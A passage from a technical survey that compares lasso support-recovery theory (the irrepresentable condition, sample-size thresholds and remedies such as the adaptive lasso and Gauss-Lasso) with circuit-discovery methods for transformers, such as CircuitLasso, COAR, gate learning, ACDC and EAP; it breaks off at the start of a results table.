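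The same thing could happen with attention heads. Suppose heads A and B each contribute one number to a model's logit difference, with weights 2 and 3. Head C attends to much the same tokens, so its output is ⅔A + ⅔B plus some independent variation, but no later part of the model uses it. An analyst who records the three outputs on many prompts and uses the lasso to predict the logit difference from them will select C before A or B. If A instead lowered the logit difference, the lasso would correctly select A and B and leave out C, even with the same correlations between heads. Ablating C would reveal the mistake, because the model's output would not change. This example doesn't show whether a search that learns gates would make the same mistake.

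### How much correlation is too much

Javanmard and Montanari extend the example to any number of relevant variables. In their version, s relevant variables are independent of one another and have positive effects, and one irrelevant variable has a correlation of a with each of them. Then T = sa, so the lasso fails when a exceeds 1/s. This threshold is 0.5 for two relevant variables and about 0.038 for 26, the number of heads in the IOI circuit.

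The name "irrepresentable" can mislead. In this design, the relevant variables explain a share sa² of the irrelevant variable's variance, which is 1/s at the threshold a = 1/s. The lasso can therefore fail because of an irrelevant variable even when the relevant ones explain little of its variance: about 4% with 26 relevant variables, and 0.1% with 1,000.

These failures require the small correlations to line up with the signs of the effects. If the signs were random, the terms would largely cancel and the total would typically be around a√s, which cannot exceed 1. But the signs do line up when the irrelevant variable tracks the outcome, because it then tends to correlate with each relevant variable in the direction of that variable's effect. A network component that represents the model's answer without contributing to it would be such a variable.

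At the other extreme, when only one variable is relevant, the irrepresentable condition holds because T is an ordinary correlation and below 1. It therefore holds in the earlier example, where y = x₁ + ε and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. But the margin is only 0.01, and a smaller margin requires more observations. If the correlation in the sample is exactly 0.99 and λ = 0.5, the lasso needs about 2,200 observations to exclude x₂ 95% of the time.

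Zhao and Yu also show that, whatever the pattern of correlations, the condition holds if no two variables have a correlation larger in size than c/(2s − 1), for some constant c below 1. For two relevant variables the limit is just under 0.33, and for 26 it is just under 0.02. They consider the limit too small to meet in practice when many variables are relevant. It cannot be relaxed in general, because T is exactly −1 when all the correlations equal −1/(2s − 1) and all the effects are positive.

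Some patterns can allow much stronger correlations. If every pair of variables has the same positive correlation, the condition holds however high that correlation is, although the margin gets thin. With 26 relevant variables and a common correlation of 0.5, T is 0.96. The condition also holds when variables form a sequence and their correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step between them. If the variables fall into blocks that do not correlate with each other, checking each block separately is enough.

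Zhao and Yu checked how often the condition holds without such a pattern. They drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes and assumed all the effects were positive. The table gives the percentage of matrices that met the condition.

| Share of variables that are relevant | 8 variables | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 100% | 93.7% | 83.1% | 68.6% | 43.0% | 19.5% |
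| 1/4 | 72.7% | 44.9% | 22.3% | 4.3% | <1% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 33.8% | 8.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 100% figure is for a single relevant variable, which is the safe case. Typical correlations in these matrices are about 1/√p in size, where p is the number of variables, so they fall from around 0.35 at 8 variables to 0.06 at 256. The condition still fails more often as p grows, because each total has more terms. A network's activations are not random draws of this kind, so the percentages are a poor guide to any particular model. The trend is more informative, since a circuit search may have tens of thousands of candidates.

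Zhao and Yu also tested how well the condition predicts the lasso's performance in a finite sample. They generated 100 designs, each with 100 observations of 32 variables, 5 of which were relevant. Of these designs, 67 violated the condition. For each design they simulated 1,000 sets of outcomes and recorded how often at least one value of λ gave the right variables and signs. The lasso almost always succeeded when the largest |T| was below 0.8 and almost never when it was above 1.3. The success rate changed fastest around 1, as the theory predicts.

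An analyst can rarely check the condition on real data, because it depends on which variables are relevant and on the signs of their effects. Testing it on the variables the lasso selects does not help. Javanmard and Montanari note that, without noise, the selected set always satisfies the inequality with ≤, because the inequality is one of the conditions that define the lasso's solution. In the three-variable example, the lasso selects every variable, so none is left that could violate the condition.

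### Effects too weak to survive

Even when the irrepresentable condition holds, the lasso drops a relevant variable if its coefficient is too small. The coefficient has to exceed the sum of the noise in its estimate and the shrinkage, which is the variable's entry in λ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁).

When the relevant variables are independent, each coefficient shrinks by λ, as it would with a single variable. Correlation can increase or decrease this shrinkage, depending on the signs of the effects. If two relevant variables have a correlation of 0.9 and their effects have the same sign, each coefficient shrinks by λ/1.9, or about half of λ. If the signs are opposite, each shrinks by λ/0.1, or ten times λ. Two components with similar outputs and opposing effects are therefore especially easy to lose. Their effects mostly cancel, so dropping both reduces accuracy only slightly.

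How small λ can be depends on the noise. Across n observations, an irrelevant variable has some covariance with the noise by chance, typically about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The largest of p such covariances is about σ√(2 ln p / n), and λ has to exceed it to keep out all the irrelevant variables. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. With that many candidate variables and 10,000 observations, the threshold is about 0.046σ. The lasso cannot reliably find effects smaller than that without also letting in irrelevant variables. Halving the smallest detectable effect takes four times as many observations.

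Earlier guarantees, including Zhao and Yu's, required coefficients to be at least of the order of √(s/n). Wainwright lowered this threshold to σ√(log p / n), which is a large improvement when hundreds of variables are relevant. The threshold can't fall much further because, as Javanmard and Montanari point out, no method can reliably distinguish a coefficient from zero if it is much smaller than σ/√n.

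Omidiran and Wainwright (2008), in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*, give a simple argument for a limit of this kind. Suppose an analyst knows every coefficient except one, and knows the size of that one but not its sign. After subtracting everything known, the analyst has n noisy measurements of a single number, and their average has a standard error of σ/√n. If the coefficient is as large as that standard error, the average has the wrong sign 16% of the time. An analyst who knows less cannot do better, so the product of the sample size and the squared coefficient must grow without limit for the probability of error to approach zero.

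### How many observations the lasso needs

Wainwright worked out the required sample size for the case in which all p variables are independent and normally distributed. Exact recovery depends on whether n is above or below a threshold of about

n ≈ 2s · log(p − s).

In large problems, the lasso almost surely fails below the threshold, whatever λ is, and almost surely succeeds above it if λ is suitable and the effects are strong enough. The full formula adds s + 1 to the threshold, which makes little difference when p is large.

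The formula follows from the lasso's shrinkage, which can let in irrelevant variables even when all the variables are independent. The lasso shrinks each of the s relevant coefficients by about λ, which leaves a residual with a variance of about sλ². Each irrelevant variable has a chance covariance with this residual, typically around λ√(s/n), and the largest of the p − s covariances is about λ√(2s · log(p − s)/n). The lasso excludes all the irrelevant variables only if this is below λ, which requires n to exceed 2s · log(p − s).

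For p = 32,500 and s = 1,000 (roughly the size of the IOI circuit), the threshold is about 21,000 observations. For s = 20, it is about 420. The number of relevant variables matters far more than the number of candidates, since doubling s roughly doubles the threshold, while doubling p raises it by only about 7%. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates for an idealised design, whereas a network's edges are neither independent nor normally distributed, and their effects are not additive.

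Wainwright tested the threshold in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, running 200 trials for each setting. The success rate rose steeply from zero around the predicted sample size, and more steeply when there were more variables.

For correlated variables, Wainwright proves only an upper and a lower limit for the threshold. The upper limit grows with 1/η², where η is the margin by which the irrepresentable condition holds. With a margin of 0.1, the guarantee can require 100 times as many observations as for independent variables. Even a 20-edge circuit could then need 42,000 observations for the guarantee to hold, though the lasso may succeed with fewer.

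Noise also reduces the size of the support that can be recovered. Without noise, an analyst can find the coefficients that fit the data perfectly and have the smallest sum of absolute values. When the number of observations is proportional to p, this method recovers supports that make up a fixed fraction of the p variables. With noise and the same number of observations, the lasso can recover only supports whose share of the variables shrinks to zero as p grows.

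### What any method could achieve

Some of these requirements come from the problem itself and others from the lasso. To separate them, *Information-theoretic limits on sparsity recovery in the high-dimensional and noisy setting* (Wainwright, 2007) analyses the best possible method for independent normal variables when s is known. This method tries every set of s variables and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. For 20 variables out of 32,500 there are about 10⁷² sets, too many to try, but the analysis shows the limit on what any method could recover from the data.

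When the s relevant variables are a vanishing fraction of all p variables and their squared coefficients are around 1/s, the ideal method needs on the order of s · log(p − s) observations in many cases. The lasso needs the same number up to a constant factor, so a cleverer method would gain little. When the relevant variables are a fixed fraction of the total and their effects are not too weak, the ideal method needs only a number of observations proportional to p, while the lasso needs more by a factor that grows with log p.

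Strong effects also open a gap when few variables are relevant. Gamarnik and Zadik (2017), in *Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression. Algorithmic Barriers and a Local Search Algorithm*, consider coefficients that are all either 0 or 1. The smallest sample from which any method could find nearly all of the support is then about

n* = 2s · log p / log(2s/σ² + 1).

For p = 32,500, s = 20 and σ = 1, this is about 110 observations, compared with 420 for the lasso. Gamarnik and Zadik conjecture that no fast algorithm can close the gap, because all known ones need a sample on the order of s · log p.

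Gamarnik and Zadik study the sets of s variables that fit the data almost as well as possible. When the sample size n is larger than n* but well below s · log p, these sets fall into two groups. One group overlaps heavily with the true support and the other hardly at all, with nothing in between. An algorithm that improves its answer a little at a time can get stuck in the wrong group. Once n is a large enough multiple of s · log p, the gap between the groups disappears, and they prove that a simple local search then finds the support. This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the problem is hard.

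### Remedies and what they cost

The irrepresentable condition is a limitation of the lasso. In the three-variable example, the correct pair, x₁ and x₂, clearly predicts y best, with a mean squared error of 1, compared with 1.8 for x₂ and x₃ and 2.8 for x₁ and x₃. According to Zhao and Yu, the lasso fails because it shrinks the large coefficients too much, and the irrelevant variable enters to make up for what they no longer explain.

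**Best subset selection** penalizes the number of variables instead of the size of their coefficients, so it causes no shrinkage. The usual circuit objective, which counts edges, has the same form. Zhao and Yu note that classical criteria of this type always find the support given enough data, but that the search is intractable even for moderate numbers of variables. A compromise is to run the lasso first and then search for the best subset among the variables it selects, which found the right variables in Zhao and Yu's simulations. The lasso suits the first step because, with a small λ and enough data, it tends to include too many variables but not to miss relevant ones.

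If there are fewer variables than observations, an even simpler method works. The analyst fits ordinary least squares and drops every variable whose coefficient is below a cutoff in absolute value. In Zhao and Yu's large-sample simulations, the lasso did no better than this, even when the irrepresentable condition held. But ordinary least squares has no unique solution when the variables outnumber the observations, which is the case the lasso is mainly for.

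**The adaptive lasso** keeps the L1 penalty but gives each variable its own penalty weight, which is lower for variables with larger coefficients in an initial estimate. Suppose the initial estimate in the example comes from ordinary least squares with 1,000 observations and σ = 1, and each penalty weight is λ divided by the absolute initial coefficient. The penalty weights are then about λ/2 for x₁ and λ/3 for x₂. The initial coefficient of x₃ is typically around 0.1, so its penalty weight is about 10λ. After shrinkage, the covariance of x₃ with the residual is only 0.56λ, well below 10λ, so its coefficient stays at zero.

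The adaptive lasso depends on a good initial estimate, because it also penalizes a relevant variable heavily if that variable's initial estimate is near zero. According to Javanmard and Montanari, the method's original guarantee covers only a fixed number of variables and a growing sample. In the conference version of their paper, they mention a later result that covers high-dimensional problems but requires coefficients of the order of s√(log p / n). That is s times the usual minimum, so with 20 relevant variables the effects would have to be about 20 times as strong.

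**Nonconvex penalties** start out like the lasso's but level off, so they do not shrink large coefficients. The minimax concave penalty (MCP), for example, rises at the rate λ near zero, and this rate falls steadily to zero at a coefficient of bλ, where b is a constant the analyst chooses. *Support recovery without incoherence* (Loh and Wainwright, 2014) proves that such penalties can recover the support even when the irrepresentable condition fails. The solution is then the one that ordinary least squares would give if the analyst knew the support in advance. A nonconvex objective can have many local optima, but under the paper's assumptions there is only one, so a simple descent algorithm can find it.

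Those assumptions require stronger effects when the variables overlap more. For the MCP, 1/b must be below the smallest eigenvalue of the variables' correlation matrix. This eigenvalue measures how far the variables are from being linear combinations of one another, and it is zero if two of them are exact duplicates. Every relevant coefficient must also exceed λ(b + k) plus a noise term, where k is at least 1 and grows as the relevant variables become more correlated. In the three-variable example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.057 and k is 1, so b must exceed about 17.5 and the guarantee applies only to coefficients above roughly 18.5λ plus the noise term.

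Loh and Wainwright tested this on designs in which one irrelevant variable correlated with all the relevant ones, so that T was 2.5. There were 128, 256 or 512 variables, of which about √p were relevant. With the MCP and a similar penalty called SCAD, the success rate jumped from 0 to 1 as the sample grew. The lasso's success rate stayed at 0, although its coefficients still converged on the true ones. Both successful penalties levelled off faster than the theorem allows, since the equivalent of 1/b was 0.67 and the smallest eigenvalue was less than 0.5. The theorem's assumptions therefore seem stricter than necessary. But when they fail, there may be several local optima, and the answer may depend on where the algorithm starts.

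Javanmard and Montanari propose the **Gauss-Lasso** to remove the extra variables that the lasso selects. It runs the lasso, refits the selected variables by ordinary least squares, and keeps the s variables with the largest coefficients. In the three-variable example, the lasso selects all three, the refit gives coefficients near 2, 3 and 0, and the method drops x₃.

The Gauss-Lasso works under the generalised irrepresentability condition. Let T₀ be the set of variables that the lasso would select without noise and with a very small λ. T₀ always contains the support but may also contain irrelevant variables. The condition requires the variables outside T₀ to satisfy the irrepresentable inequality, by some margin, with respect to T₀ instead of the support. The inequality with ≤ always holds for T₀, so the condition adds only the margin. In the design with one troublesome variable, the lasso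 works only if that variable's correlation with each relevant variable is below 1/s, while the Gauss-Lasso works for correlations up to nearly 1/√s. With s = 100 relevant variables, this raises the limit from 0.01 to nearly 0.1.

In return, the analyst has to know s or see a clear gap between the large and small coefficients. The refit is also noisier because it includes the irrelevant variables. In the three-variable example, the standard errors for x₁ and x₂ are 2.2 times as large as they would be without x₃.

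Javanmard and Montanari tested the Gauss-Lasso on data about violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with 106 variables such as family income and unemployment. They treated the 13 variables with the largest coefficients in the full data set as the relevant ones, then tried to find them from random samples of 85 communities. With λ = 0.08, the lasso found 4 of the 13 and included 4 others. With λ = 0.01, it found 10 but included 8 others. For any λ up to 0.02, the Gauss-Lasso produced a visible gap between large and small coefficients that mostly separated the 13 from the rest. Because the 13 were chosen using estimates from a linear model, the test shows that the method can reproduce from 85 communities what least squares finds in 1,994, but it cannot show that those variables drive crime.

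## What carries over from regression to circuit search

The theorems about the lasso rest on four premises. Few variables have non-zero coefficients, their effects add up, the noise is independent of the variables, and the optimisation problem is convex, so any local minimum is also the best solution. Researchers who look for circuits solve three different sparse problems, which meet these premises to different degrees:

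- **Activation regression** predicts the activations of later components from those of earlier ones while the model runs normally.
- **Ablation regression** ablates random sets of components and predicts the output from the list of components that stayed intact.
- **Gate learning** gives every component or edge a gate and adjusts all the gates together, so that most of them close while the output changes little.

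| Premise | Activation regression | Ablation regression | Gate learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse truth | Unknown | At best approximate | No |
| Additive effects | Approximate | Approximate | Only for small changes |
| Independent noise | No | Nearly, by design | There is no noise |
| Convex problem | Yes | Yes | Not in general |
| Irrepresentable condition (no irrelevant variable too well reproduced by the relevant ones) | Not guaranteed | Holds by design if few components matter | Holds, but does not prevent omissions |

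Ablation regression is closest to the setting of the theorems. Gate learning differs most from the lasso, although it looks the most similar because its penalty is also a sum over candidates.

### Predicting later activations from earlier ones

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the lasso directly to a network's activations. Their method, CircuitLasso, records N components on M prompts in a matrix X with one row per component. The components can be neurons, attention heads or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. CircuitLasso then finds the matrix A that minimises

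‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ · Σ|Aᵢⱼ|.

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of component i in the prediction of component j, and a non-zero weight stands for an edge from i to j.

Without further constraints, the regression would predict each component from itself. General methods for learning a graph from data must also rule out loops, which is the computationally demanding part. In a transformer the order of computation is known, so Yin and colleagues fix at zero every weight that does not run from an earlier location to a later one. Within each layer, attention counts as earlier than the MLP. The problem then splits into separate lasso regressions, each predicting the activations at one location from those at all earlier locations. The method needs one forward pass per prompt and no ablations or gradients.

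Theorems about learning causal graphs from data rely on three assumptions that Yin and colleagues explicitly decline to make. The first is that the recorded components include every common cause. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries contributions from components outside the regression, and SAE features leave out part of the activations. The second is that the noise has a suitable distribution. A network's activations are deterministic, so the regression's residual is the error of the linear approximation and can depend on the variables in the regression. The third is that the relationships are linear, which attention, normalisation and MLP layers all violate. Yin and colleagues therefore call their result a "dependency skeleton", a map of which components depend on which, and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

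They still expect the non-zero weights to mark real dependencies, arguing that the lasso selects roughly the right variables when the linear model is moderately wrong. But even when the linear model is exactly right, the lasso can select the wrong variables if the irrepresentable condition fails, and recorded activations are not guaranteed to satisfy that condition.

Components respond to the same text, so their activations correlate whether or not one of them reads the other. Suppose two heads read only a signal z from the embedding. The earlier head outputs h = z + u and the later head outputs k = z + v, where z, u and v are independent and have variance 1. A regression of k on h gives a coefficient of ½, although ablating h would leave k unchanged, and more prompts only make that estimate more precise. Adding z to the regression solves the problem in this example, because h and k are independent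 given z. The researcher couldn't do this without having recorded z, and it wouldn't be enough if both heads computed the same nonlinear function of z.

Yin and colleagues found such a link in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 8,551 grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from the CoLA dataset and regressed the SAE features of each layer on those of the previous layer. The resulting circuit contains an edge from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words that end in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and attribute it to the two concepts often appearing together in the data. One of the sentences is "He said that himself was hungry." GPT-2 passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect the feature at "himself". The regression averages each feature over the whole sentence, so it cannot account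 for token order.

As in regression, a λ that predicts well tends to let in too many variables. To link the last layer's features to the grammaticality labels, Yin and colleagues tried five values of λ and chose the one with the best test accuracy, 72.8%. At that value, 14% of the coefficients, or about 4,600 of 32,768, had absolute values above 0.41. Because λ was chosen for accuracy, these coefficients are weak evidence about which features the model uses.

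The more direct test uses InterpBench, the collection of small transformers with planted circuits. Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG, two methods that use gradients to score each edge separately. They used the 16 main synthetic models and the IOI model, and counted each missed or spurious edge as one error. For this test they pooled the normal prompts with the corrupted versions that EAP and EAP-IG use. Pooling adds variation, but a changed word affects every component that responds to it, so the added variation does not separate one component from another.

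| Method | Errors per model (17 models) | Seconds per model (17 models) | Missed edges per model (16 models) | Spurious edges per model (16 models) | Average share of true edges found (16 models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 1.90 | 0.44 | 40% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 49% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 30% |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. A nonlinear version made slightly fewer errors (2.84) than the linear one but took 3.7 times as long. In the 16 synthetic models, missed edges account for 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, and Yin and colleagues argue that missing an edge usually does less harm than including a spurious one.

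The error counts look less impressive given how small the circuits are. The 16 synthetic circuits have only 53 edges in total, and nine of them have just two each. A method that returned no edges would therefore average 3.31 errors per model, compared with 2.35 for CircuitLasso, 2.19 for EAP-IG and 3.08 for EAP. None of the three methods achieved support recovery, which requires finding the complete circuit without error, on any of the 16 models.

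### Regressing the output on random ablations

A researcher who can intervene does not have to accept the correlations that the prompts happen to produce. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use random experiments instead. For a single input, their method COAR ablates a random subset of components, records the output and repeats this tens of thousands of times. It then fits

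f(m) ≈ b + Σ wⱼmⱼ

by ordinary least squares. The mask mⱼ is 1 if component j is intact and 0 if it is ablated. For image classifiers, the output f(m) is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

The variables in this regression are the masks, not the activations. Two heads may have nearly identical outputs on every prompt, but this doesn't make their masks correlated, because the experimenter draws the masks at random. Shah and colleagues always ablate the same number of components, which gives any two of the N masks a slight negative correlation of −1/(N − 1). With N = 2,306, the smallest number in their main experiments, this is about −0.0004. The irrepresentable condition requires a certain total to stay below 1. If s components matter, that total is at most s/(N − s), so the condition holds whenever fewer than half of the components matter.

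The coefficients have a clear meaning. If the experimenter ablates each component independently with probability α, the coefficient of component j in a very large sample is

wⱼ = E[f | mⱼ = 1] − E[f | mⱼ = 0].

This coefficient is the average effect of restoring component j while a random fraction α of the others remains ablated, so it depends on α as well as on the network. For example, if either of two identical components is enough to produce an output of 1, restoring one helps only when the other is ablated. Each then has a coefficient of α, which is 0.1 if the experimenter ablates a tenth of the components and 0.5 if the experimenter ablates half. Ablating one component at a time corresponds to α close to 0 and would show no effect for either. A component with a coefficient of zero may still be used, since it may help in some contexts and do equal harm in others.

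The residual contains whatever the separate effects cannot explain, including effects that depend on several components jointly. When the masks are independent, the residual is uncorrelated with every mask, so it behaves much like noise. It makes the estimates less precise but does not shift them towards the wrong components. The theorems apply only approximately, because they assume the residual is fully independent of the masks, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated with them.

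Shah and colleagues used COAR to predict how ablating new random sets of 5% of the filters would affect a ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 convolutional filters. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true outputs, so they account for roughly 42% of the variance. Adding up the effects of ablating single filters gave a correlation of only 0.34. For a smaller classifier, they fitted the coefficients to random ablations of 10% of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 for new ablations of the same size and 0.68 for ablations of 15%. The additive approximation is useful but far from exact, and it works best near the ablation fraction α used to fit it.

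Some of their results suggest that narrow behaviours depend heavily on a few components. Ablating three filters of the ResNet-50 corrected its mistake on one image, a ballpoint pen that it had labelled a keyboard. Ablating eight reduced its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without affecting its overall accuracy. They also trained a classifier on images in which a small blue square often marked aeroplanes. Adding the square to test images cut its accuracy to 37%, and ablating 25 of its 2,306 filters restored its accuracy on those images to 84%. But a few large coefficients do not imply that the others are zero, and least squares almost never returns exact zeros.

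COAR has no sparsity penalty, so it needs more ablations than there are components. For the ResNet-50, it needs 100,000 per input. A lasso on the same masks could need far fewer if the true coefficients were sparse. If 500 of the 22,720 filters mattered, Wainwright's threshold for independent variables would be about 10,000 ablations. For a circuit in GPT-2 small with as many edges as the IOI circuit, it would be about 22,000, fewer than the 32,491 forward passes needed to test every edge once. These estimates are rough because masks are not normally distributed and the joint effects add to the noise.

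### How gates work

Gate learning also intervenes on the network, but it moves all the gates towards a good circuit instead of choosing ablations at random. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, define a partly open gate as a mixture. A component with gate g outputs

g · (its computed value) + (1 − g) · (its value on another prompt).

This makes the output a smooth function of the gates, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust thousands of them at once. But a circuit needs gates of exactly 0 or 1, and rounding a gate of 0.5 may change the output considerably. Two kinds of random gate reduce this problem.

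The hard concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018, adds random noise to a learned number and squashes the result into the interval from 0 to 1. It then stretches that interval to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The gate is therefore often exactly 0 (closed) or 1 (fully open), but the probabilities of these two values change smoothly with the learned number. If that number is 0, the gate under the usual settings is closed in about 17% of draws, fully open in another 17%, and partly open in the rest. The penalty is the probability that the gate is not closed.

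The Gumbel-sigmoid gate, which Chen and colleagues use, also adds noise to a learned number ℓ and squashes the sum. It rounds the result to 0 or 1 when computing the model's output but ignores the rounding when computing gradients, a method called the straight-through estimator. The rounded gate is open with probability σ(ℓ), where σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^−ℓ). The penalty is the average of σ(ℓ) over all edges, which is the expected share of edges in the circuit.

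The main methods combine these gates with different ablations and different ways of controlling size:

| Method | Gate | Ablated value | What controls the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork Probing, as adapted for circuits | Hard concrete | Value on a corrupted prompt | λ |
| Edge Pruning | Hard concrete | Value on a corrupted prompt, or an average | Target size |
| DiscoGP | Gumbel-sigmoid | Zero | λ, with a separate penalty for incompleteness |
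| Matryoshka Attribution | Fixed mixture, no randomness | Value on another prompt | A budget drawn at random at each step |

Subnetwork Probing originally looked for a part of a model from which a simple classifier could read off linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues removed the classifier, rewarded agreement with the full model instead, and replaced zero ablation with corrupted activations. Matryoshka Attribution has no sparsity penalty. At each step it samples a budget k and shifts all the gates by a common amount until they add up to k. This ranks the components, so a researcher can read off a circuit of any size. Arora and colleagues estimate that training the older gate methods separately at each size takes about 50 times as much compute.

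### What the gate penalty selects

The following derivation does not come from a published paper. It shows which components a gate search would keep if their effects were additive, as they approximately are when the changes are small.

Let F(x) be the full model's output on prompt x, such as a logit difference, and let F_g(x) be the output with gates g. Let aᵢ(x) be the contribution of component i: the amount by which the output would fall if the researcher ablated that component alone. A gate gᵢ removes a share 1 − gᵢ of this contribution, so to first order

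F(x) − F_g(x) ≈ Σ (1 − gᵢ) aᵢ(x).

If the search measures disagreement by the squared difference, it minimises

E[(Σ (1 − gᵢ) aᵢ(x))²] + λ · Σ gᵢ,

where E is the average over prompts. The KL divergence leads to nearly the same expression. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is about p(1 − p)/2 times the squared change in the logit difference, as long as that change is small.

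This is a lasso problem in which the outcome is Σaᵢ(x), the variables are the contributions aᵢ(x), and the coefficients are the gates. Setting every gate to 1 fits perfectly, so the true coefficient of every contributing component is 1. The support therefore contains every component that affects the outcome on any prompt, which in a trained network could be nearly all components. The lasso theorems, by contrast, describe how to find a few non-zero coefficients among many zeros.

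In this simplified problem, the irrepresentable condition holds trivially because a component outside the support contributes zero on every prompt. Opening its gate adds λ to the penalty without improving the fit. The risk is leaving out components that the model uses.

If the contributions are uncorrelated and average zero, closing the gate of component i raises the disagreement by E[aᵢ²] and lowers the penalty by λ. The search therefore keeps exactly the components with E[aᵢ²] greater than λ, which amounts to ranking components by strength and applying a cutoff. In regression, the noise level is a guide to how large λ should be. Here there is no noise, and the data don't determine the cutoff. As λ approaches zero, the search returns every component that has any effect.

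Correlated contributions cause a more serious problem, because they can cancel. Suppose three components contribute 3, 1 and −1 on every prompt, so the model's output is 3.

| Components kept | Output | Squared disagreement | Disagreement plus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | 3λ |
| First and second | 4 | 1 | 1 + 2λ |
| First only | 3 | 0 | λ |
| None | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Keeping only the first component is best for every λ between 0 and 9. The penalty removes the other two, even though the model uses both. Ablating the second alone reduces the output from 3 to 2, and ablating the third alone raises it from 3 to 4. Using more prompts or a smaller λ does not restore them.

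The cancellation does not need to be exact. Suppose two contributions each have mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of −0.9 with each other, and are uncorrelated with the rest. Closing one gate adds 1 to the mean squared error, but closing both adds only 0.2. The search drops the pair once λ exceeds 0.1, whereas each component, judged alone, would survive until λ reached 1.

Whether the search reaches the smallest value of the objective depends on the type of gate. With gates that are fixed mixtures, the first-order problem is convex, like the lasso. In the example above, the first gate settles at 1 − λ/18 and the other two at 0. With gates that are randomly 0 or 1, the expected disagreement is an average over complete circuits, and the problem is no longer convex. If all three gates are nearly always open, the second and third rarely close at the same time. Closing either of them slightly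 more often then raises the expected disagreement by more than it lowers the penalty, provided λ is below 1. Gradient descent that starts there keeps all three components, which gives a more complete account of the model, even though keeping only the first would make the objective lower.

The results on linear support recovery do not directly apply to networks with several nonlinear layers, as *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (Bagherian, Gornet et al., 2021) points out. The paper studies biological circuits, where the task is to infer the connections from inputs and outputs alone. In its simulations based on the retina, the true circuits had 36 or 96 non-zero connections. A network with around 500 adjustable connections, fitted with an L1 penalty, recovered most of the structure when the researchers fixed the sign of each connection in advance. Without the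 sign constraints, recovery failed completely.

Circuit search is easier than regression in one respect, because the weights are already known. But signs still matter. Gates cannot be negative, but the contributions they multiply can have either sign, so the second and third components can cancel. If all contributions had the same sign on every prompt, dropping several components would always cause at least as much error as dropping any one of them.

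### Testing and scoring one edge at a time

ACDC, the greedy algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges one at a time instead of optimising all the gates at once. It deletes an edge if ablating it raises the disagreement by less than the threshold τ. Because ACDC actually ablates each edge, it does not rely on a linear approximation, but it needs a forward pass of the model for every edge.

Because ACDC judges each removal separately, it can keep components that cancel. Applied to the contributions 3, 1 and −1, with squared disagreement and τ below 1, it keeps all three, because removing any one of them costs at least 1. With a larger threshold, the result can depend on the order. Take τ = 4:

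- If ACDC tests the components in the order 1, 2, 3, it keeps the first, because removing it would raise the disagreement by 9. It then removes the other two, and the output remains 3.
- If it starts with the third component, it removes it and the disagreement rises to 1. Removing the first then raises the disagreement only to 4, because the two errors partly cancel, so ACDC removes that as well. It ends with the second component alone and an output of 1.

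Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting the researcher must choose, and it affected the result in one of their experiments. They also tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC selected 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is a good sign, although the hand-found circuit is itself a hypothesis about the model.

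Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much cheaper. It estimates the effect of ablating each edge as

(clean signal − corrupted signal) · (gradient of the output with respect to that signal).

This is a first-order estimate of the contribution aᵢ(x) in the derivation above. A single backward pass computes the gradients for all edges, so the compute required hardly depends on the number of edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the highest scores.

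The estimate fails when the gradient changes between the corrupted signal and the clean one. Suppose a signal h is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the network computes the smaller of h and 1. Ablating the signal changes the output by 1, but the gradient at h = 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge zero. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two values. With five points, the number Mueller and colleagues use, the score is 0.6, and with more points it approaches the correct value of 1. One version of EAP-IG moves the model's input from corrupted to clean, and another moves the internal activations, which takes more passes.

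Arora and colleagues prove that the first gradient in their gate method is equivalent to an attribution score of the same type as EAP's, and that one step of simple gradient descent gives integrated gradients on average. This is useful only if the loss is something like the logit difference. A loss that measures disagreement with the full model has zero gradient when all gates are open, because the disagreement is already zero, its minimum.

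Scoring edges separately has an advantage when their effects are additive. In the example with cancelling components, the scores are 3, 1 and −1, so a cutoff below 1 on their absolute values identifies all the components the model uses, while joint optimisation drops two of them. Ranking edges by their separate scores is less reliable when effects are not additive. Tan and colleagues show that the joint effect of two edges entering the same component can differ from the sum of their separate effects, by an amount that depends on the curvature of the output and on both signals.

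### How well these methods recover planted circuits

Mueller and colleagues compared several of these methods on a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit ranks above a random edge outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.5. The table also gives each method's CMD on the same task in GPT-2 small. CMD is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

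| Method | Recovery of the planted circuit (AUROC) | Faithfulness gap in GPT-2 small (CMD) |
|---|---|---|
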